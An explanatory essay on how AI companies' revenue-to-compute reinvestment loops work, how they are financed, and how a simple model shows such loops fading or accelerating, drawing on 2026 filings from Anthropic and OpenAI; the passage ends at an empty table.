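# AI Profits, Compute and Runaway Growth: How to Judge a Reinvestment Loop and What Has Slowed Such Loops Before

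## What the reinvestment loop is

An AI company's reinvestment loop is the cycle in which it spends revenue on compute, uses the compute to improve its models, and earns more revenue from the better models. Compute is the computing power the company uses to train models, run experiments and serve customers. It is mostly time on specialised chips in very large data centres, and AI companies rent much of it from others.

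Ordinary businesses have loops like this too, as when a bakery buys a second oven with the profit from the first. But the second oven only bakes more of the same bread, whereas extra chips let an AI company serve more customers and also build a better model to sell them. This double effect is central to the case for a strong loop in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. According to the essay, a company that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies of its model, and each copy is also more capable.

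The companies describe themselves in these terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), finance chief of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, says compute leads to research, better models, wider adoption and revenue, and that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that its work "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Both companies were trying to persuade investors. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), economists with no such motive, also regard it as self-evident in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loop already operates inside single firms. It is much harder to establish how strong the loop is.

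### One dollar, once round

Suppose a customer pays an AI company one dollar. (The amounts are invented for illustration.) Running the customer's requests on chips costs the company 40 cents, and sales staff, customer support, offices and lawyers cost another 10 cents. A mature company in a stable industry might pay the remaining 50 cents to its owners, but this one spends 35 cents on compute for research and 15 cents on researchers' salaries.

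Compute and research now account for 90 cents of the dollar, including the compute used to serve customers. This fraction, here 90 percent, is the reinvested share.

The researchers try out ideas, keep the ones that work, and use them to train a new model. If the new model is better, sales can rise because people who found the old one useless for their job sign up and existing customers give it more of their work. A model can also earn more by wasting less of the customer's money. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues that customers pay for finished work, so a more expensive model that gets a task right the first time may cost them less than a cheap one that needs retries and supervision. Some months later, with luck, the company has earned back more than it spent.

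A better model may also bring its developer little revenue, because most of the benefit can go to the people who use it. Cunningham and colleagues think revenue probably captures a small share of the value that AI creates. They cite experiments that measured how much money people would want in exchange for giving up AI chatbots, and the answers implied a benefit to users well above what the companies earn. A rival may also release something better in the meantime, in which case the research spending gains the company very little.

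The circle is misleading about timing. Companies have to order compute years before they use it, and Friar concedes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of customers and sometimes behind them. So this year's revenue mostly pays for chips the company ordered earlier, based on a guess about how much revenue it would have. A contract for future compute is called a compute commitment, and the company owes the money whether or not the revenue arrives.

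### Training, experiments and inference

Training compute produces the model. Its largest use is the final training run, a long calculation over huge amounts of data that sets the internal numbers of the model the company will release.

Experimental compute is used for everything before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas that may not work, and training whole models that the company never releases. According to Epoch AI, the research group they write for, people in the industry call the trial runs "derisking runs".

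Inference compute runs a finished model, for example when a customer types a question and the model produces an answer. It accounts for the 40 cents above.

At three AI companies, final training runs took a minority of the spending on research compute. Denain and Wu studied two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, which are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed this spending when they listed their shares. For each released model, they estimated the number of calculations in the final run, worked out how many hours of chip time that would take at realistic speeds, and multiplied by the rental price. They then compared the totals with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. Three companies is a small sample, and the margins of error are wide. Chips also stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of dollars.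 Still, the result held across companies that differ greatly in size and country.

So most of the 35 cents in the loop goes to finding out what works. That search is expensive, but its results are fairly cheap to copy. A rival who reads the publications, hears the rumours or trains on the leader's outputs can skip part of it. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found mixed evidence. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that was catching up, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

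AI companies also use inference to run their own models as assistants to their researchers, which brings in no revenue directly. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of a model family, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had multiplied within six months. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on what AI companies spend on inference for research and found almost none.

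### Revenue, shares and debt

So far the company has spent only what it takes in. If it raises research compute from 35 cents to 95 cents, it spends $1.60 for every dollar that comes in. The reinvested share is then 150 percent, and somebody else has to supply the other 60 cents.

One way to get them is to sell shares. An investor gives the company cash in exchange for part ownership. The company never has to repay the cash, and the investor hopes to receive a share of later profits or sell the shares at a higher price. The other way is debt, which the company must repay with interest by a fixed date, even if the new model fails. Long leases are much like debt in this respect. Forlini describes a plan by Anthropic to lease data centres that partners will set up and run for it, and the rent on a five-year lease is due in bad years as well as good ones. Revenue is the only one of the three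 sources that doesn't commit the company to repaying anyone or sharing future profits.

An AI company's investors are sometimes also its suppliers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a round of new investment that came partly from Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Amazon, which rents out data centres. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and new compute from Nvidia. This is supplier financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in its own customer, who spends the money on the seller's products. Anthropic's position is more complicated still. Forlini found in the company's prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply it with compute, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it.

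A better model can also fund the loop by attracting investors before it has attracted many customers, and investors will keep paying as long as they expect the sales to come. Cunningham and colleagues judge that AI companies have relied mainly on this route, with outside investment covering more of their spending than revenue does. Readers can check this for each firm in its accounts.

### Elasticity

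Economists measure how strongly one step of the loop affects the next with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on compute and has $200 million in revenue. It raises its compute spending by 1 percent, to $101 million. The next year's revenue is $201.2 million, 0.6 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, so the elasticity of revenue to compute spending is 0.6.

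The extra million brought in $1.2 million, but revenue rose by a smaller percentage than spending did. People who argue about AI spending often consider only one of these comparisons. The dollar comparison shows whether a step pays for itself, and the percentage comparison shows whether growth can sustain itself. The elasticity of next year's revenue to this year's compute spending is called the returns exponent. A loop fades if the exponent is below 1 and can speed up if it is above 1.

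The word "caused" matters in that definition. Friar notes that OpenAI's revenue and compute grew at nearly the same pace from 2023 to 2025, and she believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. She may be right, but revenue and compute would also grow together if the customers came first and the company rented chips to keep up with them, so their matching growth doesn't show which explanation is correct.

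A loop with several steps has an elasticity for each step. In the simplest case, Cunningham and colleagues multiply these elasticities to get the strength of the whole loop, so one weak step (say, from better models to higher sales) weakens any loop that includes it.

### The research loop

People often confuse the reinvestment loop with the research loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. AI researchers look for better algorithms, meaning methods that produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute. If models can do some of that research, better algorithms yield better models, which find still better algorithms. The research loop needs no new money. It uses chips and electricity, but a company could in principle run it on the chips it already has.

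Two hypothetical cases show how the reinvestment loop differs from the research loop. If a company could not get any more chips for two years, however much it earned, the reinvestment loop would stop because the company could not spend its revenue on compute. The research loop could continue. If AI turned out to be no help in research, the research loop would never start, but the company could still spend its revenue on more chips for human researchers.

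*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the Oxford research institute Forethought, similarly distinguishes a software loop from two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. It also warns that feedback alone does not produce acceleration, and this applies to every loop discussed here. For example, the economy uses its output to build machines that make more output, and it can do so at a steady pace for a very long time.

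The loops probably run at different speeds. A company can change its software in days, while a data centre takes years to plan and build. 80,000 Hours estimates months for a take-off through algorithms and five to 20 years for one through chips and robots. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

The two loops meet first in the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's engineers set their model GPT‑5.6 Sol to work on the software that serves it. The model rewrote the core code that does the arithmetic on the chips. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model, which guesses the next few words so that the large model only has to check them. This work made serving cheaper. In the invented example, if similar work cuts the 40 cents to 32, the company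 has 8 cents more for research without finding a new customer or investor.

It does not have to keep the 8 cents. The day after those engineers published their account, OpenAI cut the prices of two cheaper models in the same family. The company is betting that lower prices will make more tasks worth handing to AI. That depends on another elasticity, how strongly usage responds to price.

The research loop also depends on money from the reinvestment loop, because AI researchers need compute both to run on and to test their ideas with experiments. If experiments are the main limit on research, smarter models will not speed it up much until somebody pays for more chips.

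The research loop could also speed up without adding much revenue. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make AI useful across the economy. A model might become very good at tuning other models while remaining mediocre at most of the work that customers would pay for. Anthropic appears to be counting on the research loop to raise revenue. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not build such AI. If he is right, people who buy the shares are financing the reinvestment loop in the hope that it leads to the research loop.

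How much such a loop matters depends on who pays for the compute (customers, shareholders or lenders), whether the loop speeds up or fades, whether it concentrates the market in one firm, and what slows it. A leader with more revenue can buy more compute and pull further ahead, but a rival who copies the results of the leader's experiments gets a similar model for less. The loop can slow if shareholders ask for profits to be paid as dividends instead of spent on chips, if lenders stop lending, or if governments change how much of a data centre's cost a company may deduct for tax or which competitors it may buy.

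## Finding out who pays for an AI company's compute

Customers, shareholders and lenders can all pay for an AI company's compute, and its accounts show how much came from each. Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, when it filed its S-1, the prospectus for its share sale. It added third-quarter figures in an amendment a week later. OpenAI's figures have mostly become public through news reports, which give less detail.

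Reading the accounts takes six steps:

1. Divide revenue by total operating costs in the same period. The result is cost coverage, and at 100 percent a company pays its running costs without outside money.
2. Find compute among the costs, and separate the part that serves customers from the part that goes into research.
3. Look up operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations, before it buys buildings and equipment and before it raises money. It can differ a lot from profit, because some costs take no cash and some customers pay early or late.
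4. Subtract capital spending, the money that goes into buildings and equipment.
5. Add up the cash that the company raised by selling shares and borrowing.
6. List the compute commitments, with the years in which the payments fall due.

### Anthropic's accounts

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $16.956 billion between July and September 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. Its revenue therefore covered 97 percent of its operating costs, which came to about $17.5 billion.

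The table shows that quarter and the two before it. Most of the figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Subtracting the later quarters from the nine-month totals gives the costs for January to March.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
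| Cost coverage | 74% | 109% | 97% |
| Compute expense | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Customers paid for much less of this in 2025. Epoch AI, citing reports in The Information, says Anthropic's own optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, so revenue would have covered less than half of its costs. Cunningham and colleagues' view that AI companies cover more of their spending with outside investment than with revenue was therefore right about Anthropic in 2025, but it no longer holds for the company's running costs.

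Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. The donation charges were non-cash, and without them cost coverage would have been 109 percent, the same as in the spring.

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

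This split is easy to get wrong. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) gives $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure cost of research in the same six months, but that is more than the whole compute bill. R&D World, a trade magazine, lists almost the same amount as Anthropic's total research and development spending, so the figure almost certainly includes salaries. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. With these figures, research and serving together come to about $12.1 billion of the $16.3 billion in revenue, a reinvested share of roughly 75 percent.

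Anthropic's cash figures look better than its operating loss. Its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Cash from operations had reached $6.6 billion by the end of September, so the business brought in about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss. One reason for the difference is that Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which counts as a cost but uses no cash.

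Investors supplied far more than this. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised in total, with $131 billion still on hand. The November share sale brought in a further $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which is not included in the third-quarter accounts. So customers were paying for Anthropic's current compute, and most of the investors' money was still unspent.

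Anthropic needs a reserve of that size because, by early November 2026, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that pace.

That ratio overstates the burden, because some of the payments run until 2045. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion in total before 2031. The first year's payments are slightly larger than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. After that first year, payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If Anthropic kept earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, its revenue would then be about $200 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials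 are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Readers of the first version of the prospectus reached very different totals, depending on which contracts and leases they counted. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion, Tully at $630 billion (70 percent of it non-cancelable), Kahn at up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. When comparing two companies' commitments, it helps to check first that both totals include leases that have not started yet.

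At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than 2 percent of what it has committed to spend. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn notes that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Fast growth could close this gap, and Anthropic has beaten its forecasts before. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) describes projections for investors of $70 billion in revenue in 2028, and the company was close to that annual pace two years early. But the same projections also included about $80 billion in spending on cloud computing through 2029, and Anthropic now owes nearly that much in one year.

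### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Revenue therefore covered about 48 percent of its costs, which were about $20.9 billion. For every dollar customers paid, OpenAI needed another $1.09 from other sources.

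Comparing 48 percent with Anthropic's 97 percent is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because only the 48 percent is "adjusted", meaning that the company has left out some costs, typically the shares it gives to staff. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted profit was 15 percent of revenue, a cost coverage of about 118 percent. The two companies may not leave out the same items, but no plausible difference in definitions would close a gap that wide.

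OpenAI's audited financial statement for 2025 leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported it and the Financial Times verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Revenue was $13.07 billion, which covered 38 percent of the company's $34 billion in costs, and investors covered the shortfall. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Revenue has since come to cover a larger share of costs, but OpenAI still depends on outside money for about half of its spending.

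### The cloud companies

Neither company owns most of the chips it uses. Anthropic can keep its capital spending tiny because other companies buy the chips and rent them out, so finding out who pays requires looking at those companies' accounts. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon rent data centres to AI companies and also build them for their own models. Meta builds them mainly for itself.

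For these four, the useful comparison is between capital spending and operating cash flow. Their own quarterly reports gave these figures for July to September 2025, a year before the Anthropic quarter above:

| July–September 2025 | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Spending as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $48.4bn | $24.0bn | 49% |
| Microsoft | $45.1bn | $19.4bn | 43% |
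| Amazon | $35.5bn | $35.1bn | 99% |
| Meta | $30.0bn | $19.4bn | 65% |

All four companies covered their capital spending with cash from operations, though Amazon only barely did. Microsoft's share is too low because it leaves out equipment the company obtained through long leases. With those leases included, its capital spending was $34.9 billion, or 77 percent of its cash flow from operations. A company that can pay from operations may still borrow. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds within weeks of the end of that quarter.

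Spending has grown since, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* now puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. At the 2025 pace, the four companies in the table together generated about $640 billion a year in cash from operations. Their cash flow has presumably grown too, and other companies account for part of the trillion, but cash from operations alone was unlikely to keep up. Reuters reported in November, alongside the Bank of England's warning about AI debt, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

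Customers still supply most of the cash, but much of it comes from sales of advertising, office software, ordinary cloud storage and groceries rather than AI. These older businesses subsidise the reinvestment loop, so these companies' ability to pay for data centres is weak evidence that the data centres pay for themselves.

### Supplier financing

Some of the remaining cash has gone round in a circle. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company that rents its chips. (The amount is invented.) The money moves like this:

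1. The cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares, and its accounts show the payment as an investment.
2. The AI company signs a contract to rent chips from the cloud company, and over the next few years it pays the $10 billion back as rent.
3. The cloud company counts the rent as revenue. After it has paid for electricity and staff, most of the rent ends up in its operating cash flow.
4. If later investors pay a higher price for the AI company's shares, the cloud company also records a gain on its stake.

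The cloud company has received its own money back. But anyone who compares its capital spending with its operating cash flow, as in the table above, sees a business whose customers pay for its data centres. The $10 billion went out as an investment, which the comparison leaves out, and came back as operating cash flow. Supplier financing therefore makes the industry look more self-funding than it is.

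The AI company's own cost coverage does not change, because an investment is not revenue. Coverage rises only if the supplier also buys the AI company's models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's. Sacra notes that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so purchases by those three suppliers cannot have made up more than about a quarter of it.

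The real deals are larger, and the AI company usually promises to spend more than it receives. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Nvidia gains because cloud companies buy its chips. Amazon later agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The suppliers' investments would cover at most half of the first contract and a quarter of the second, so customers or other investors have to pay for the rest.

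In return, the suppliers get shares but little control. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners".

A supplier can also help without handing over cash, by promising to repay the customer's debts if the customer can't. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two such arrangements behind Anthropic's data centres.

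The larger one pays for chips, called TPUs, that Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers most of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders on the other $4.5 billion have no such promise.

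Lenders charge less interest on the debt that has this protection. The largest block of debt with Broadcom's backing, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent, while the debt without it pays 8.5 percent. The difference on $24 billion is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders who have the promise are also first in line for repayment.

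In the other arrangement, project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A firm called Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In exchange for this protection at one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer.

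Other companies therefore owe nearly $50 billion that they borrowed to finance compute for Anthropic. If Anthropic had borrowed the money and bought everything itself, the whole amount would have appeared at steps 4 and 5 of the reading, as capital spending and cash raised. Instead, it appears in Anthropic's accounts as rent, a little each quarter, and as an item among its commitments.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, since lenders supplied these sums for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. That seems right for 2026. But the lenders were mostly relying on Broadcom and Google, whose ability to keep their promises depends on their own businesses, and both companies earn more when AI companies buy more chips. The arrangement is also growing. Forlini lists potential financing for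 Anthropic's data centres, with $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

### Figures that mislead

AI companies sell many of their models through cloud partners, and they do not all count those sales the same way. In another invented example, a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the AI company reports $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while under net accounting it reports $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but reported revenue is 25% higher under gross accounting.

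Futurum Group points out that Anthropic reports gross revenue while its rivals report net. The difference is large. In September 2026 the press widely reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that somebody had raised this figure to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

If OpenAI's third-quarter revenue grew by the same proportion under gross accounting, it would be about $14 billion instead of $10 billion. Costs would also rise by $4 billion, so the loss would stay at $10.9 billion, but cost coverage would rise from 48 to 56 percent. Losses and cash flows are therefore safer to compare between companies than revenue is. Partner sales also affect the reinvestment loop. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that an AI company may not control the compute on which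 a partner runs its models, in which case it cannot switch that compute to research.

Net losses can mislead even more. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do those future shares, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. Anthropic's reported loss therefore grew as investors became more optimistic about its prospects. These charges came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

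Adjusted figures err in the opposite direction. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 15 percent implies a profit of about $2.5 billion in a quarter when it had an operating loss of $567 million. Leaving out the donation charges is reasonable for judging the loop, because they are unrelated to running or improving models. Leaving out shares for employees is harder to defend. An AI company that did not pay its researchers in shares would have to pay them in cash, and existing shareholders bear the cost of new shares because each one reduces their stake in the company.

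A run rate is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, but the summary at the top of its page lists that number as the company's revenue for 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. Three more months at October's pace would add $20 billion, for a total of about $53 billion. A run rate helps show how fast a company is growing, but it doesn't measure how much money the company has to pay its bills.

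### Revenue and compute

The best-known evidence that compute produces revenue is a short series from OpenAI, which uses run-rate revenue. Friar gives the company's compute, measured by the electric power its data centres can draw, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualised revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, so in each year OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt.

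The match is partly a result of the units. The 2025 figure is a run rate, while audited revenue for that year was $13.07 billion. Comparing year-end capacity with the year-end pace of sales is reasonable, but the 2025 compute bill was much larger relative to the year's actual revenue than the series suggests.

The series doesn't show that another gigawatt will bring in another $10 billion. The customers may have come first, and the compute that serves them would grow with sales even if research compute had no effect on revenue. OpenAI also had better algorithms, more staff and a better-known product each year. With only three observations and all of these rising together, nobody can separate their effects.

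The relationship between Anthropic's compute expense and its revenue has been unstable. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, compute expense rose by about 64 percent and revenue by 144 percent. Between the second and third, compute expense rose by about 78 percent and revenue by only 47 percent. The return on compute would therefore have looked excellent in the spring and poor in the summer.

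Neither estimate would mean much. Part of the summer's increase in compute expense came from a higher price for short contracts, which bought no extra computing power. Nolan adds that price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Most of the compute was used for research, which could raise revenue only after it produced a better model.

OpenAI's growth slowed at about the same time. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Williams suggests that demand for products such as Anthropic's may be nearing saturation, in which case more compute would bring in less new revenue than it used to. Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slower quarter on a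 period when rivals' models compared better, and possibly on the season. He expected growth to pick up again. Such a temporary slump would leave the return on compute unchanged.

Better evidence would come from cases where a company's compute changed for a reason unrelated to its customers. For example, a data centre might open six months late because its power connection was not ready. If revenue over the following year fell short of what the company had forecast before the delay, the shortfall would roughly measure what the missing compute was worth.

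## Calculating whether one company's loop speeds up or fades

A company that measured the cost of a late data centre in this way would learn its returns exponent, which is how strongly its revenue responds to compute. The exponent and the reinvested share determine whether the company's loop speeds up or fades.

### A one-company model

Suppose that a company's revenue depends only on what it spent on compute and research the year before:

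next year's revenue = k × (reinvested share × this year's revenue), with the part in brackets raised to the power of the returns exponent

The model and its numbers are illustrative. The constant k covers everything else that affects sales, such as the skill of the researchers and the strength of rivals. The hypothetical company starts with revenue of 100 and reinvests 70 percent of it, a little below Anthropic's 75 percent in the first half of 2026. In each case below, k has the value that brings revenue to 140 after one year. For an exponent of 1, k is 2, so every dollar spent brings in two dollars a year later.

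| Returns exponent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 140 | 183 | 227 | 449 |
| 1 | 140 | 196 | 274 | 2,893 |
| 1.2 | 140 | 210 | 340 | about 621,000 |

With an exponent of 0.8, growth slows from 40 percent in the first year to 31 percent in the second and 24 percent in the third, and revenue levels off near 538. The loop has faded, but the company can keep spending about 376 a year and taking in 538 for as long as k stays the same.

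With an exponent of 1, revenue grows by 40 percent every year. With an exponent of 1.2, the growth rate itself rises, from 40 to 50 to 62 percent. By year 10 this gives over 6,000 times the starting revenue, which is not believable because a company sooner or later runs short of customers, chips or electricity. Forethought argues that acceleration in any feedback loop is only the early part of an S-shaped curve, because returns eventually diminish.

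The cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two years, revenue is 183 if the loop is fading and 210 if it is speeding up, and a single price war could hide that gap of about 15 percent.

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, study a similar equation with continuous instead of yearly growth. Capital, such as chips and buildings, grows through reinvestment and shrinks through equipment wear and running costs. They find that capital can reach infinity in finite time only if the exponent is above 1 and the starting capital is above a critical level.

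They also give a formula for the maximum time such explosive growth takes. With no wear or running costs, it is 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1. If growth starts at 40 percent a year, the maximum is 12.5 years for an exponent of 1.2 but 125 years for 1.02, so an exponent barely above 1 makes little practical difference.

### Cutting the reinvested share

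Now the company reinvests 60 percent instead of 70, and nothing else changes.

| Returns exponent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 124 | 147 | 168 | 259 |
| 1 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 619 |
| 1.2 | 116 | 140 | 174 | about 5,100 |

With an exponent of 0.8, cutting the share by a seventh makes revenue level off near 290 instead of 538, a loss of almost half. With an exponent of 1, growth halves to 20 percent a year and stays there. With 1.2, growth drops to 16 percent in the first year but then rises, and by the sixth year it is above the original loop's starting rate of 40 percent. The cut delays the acceleration by a little over four years.

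A deeper cut, to a share below about 53 percent, does stop growth. Revenue shrinks in the first year, and the decline then speeds up, because an exponent above 1 accelerates decline as well as growth. At a share of 50 percent, revenue goes from 100 to 93, then 86, then 78.

That critical share falls as the company grows. After three years at 70 percent, the company with an exponent of 1.2 has revenue of 340 and would shrink only if its share fell below about 43 percent. A cut to 50 percent would have sent it into decline at the start, but now leaves it growing by 19 percent a year and still accelerating. Shareholders, lenders, tax law and regulators can all lower the share, and a cut affects an accelerating loop most if it comes early.

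The effect of outside money also depends on a company's size. A company that reinvests half its revenue stays at a revenue of 140, whatever its exponent, because it spends 70 and that spending brings in 140. With an exponent of 0.8, revenue that starts above or below 140 moves towards it. With an exponent of 1.2, revenue grows if it starts above 140 and shrinks if it starts below.

Suppose a company with revenue of 100 spends 50, and investors add 25 once. The next year's revenue is 148 if the exponent is 0.8 and 152 if it is 1.2. After that, revenue falls back towards 140 with the lower exponent, but keeps growing, slowly at first, with the higher one. A single round of outside money changes the company's long-run path only if the exponent is above 1. This matters to OpenAI's investors because the company spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

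### Guessing the exponent from past revenue

The companies' published figures give conflicting estimates of the exponent. Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth in revenue and compute expense implies about 1.8 for spring 2026 and about 0.7 for that summer. OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025, when revenue and compute both grew roughly tenfold, imply almost exactly 1. All three estimates compare revenue with compute in the same period, although the exponent relates compute to the following year's revenue, and none separates cause from effect.

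Rising growth rates can mislead too. In the spring of 2026 the blogger Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. An exponent above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would two companies growing at different steady rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth at both companies has slowed since.

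Investors also paid for much of the spending in those years. In the model, a reinvested share well above 100 percent produces fast growth for a while, whatever the exponent.

### Adding up several loops

The one-company model uses one exponent for all the effects of compute. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues separate the steps. They ask how much the pace of new improvements changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a company needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If the pace rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate of efficiency increases even with no growth in staff or compute, which is self-sustaining acceleration. If the pace rises by less, the growth rate falls over time.

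Two loops matter even if money plays no part. In the first, earlier discoveries can make new ones easier to find, or harder once the easy ideas are gone. The elasticity of this effect has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The second is the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths together.

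Revenue from better models can speed up progress in two more ways. It buys training compute and data, which improve the next model directly, and it buys compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, which produce better algorithms. With revenue included, acceleration sustains itself only if three terms add up to more than 1. The table shows these terms with invented elasticities. In this example, a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency speeds up new discoveries by 0.5 percent through the effect of earlier discoveries alone, so two of the terms are divided by 1 − 0.5.

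| Part of the condition | Elasticities | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
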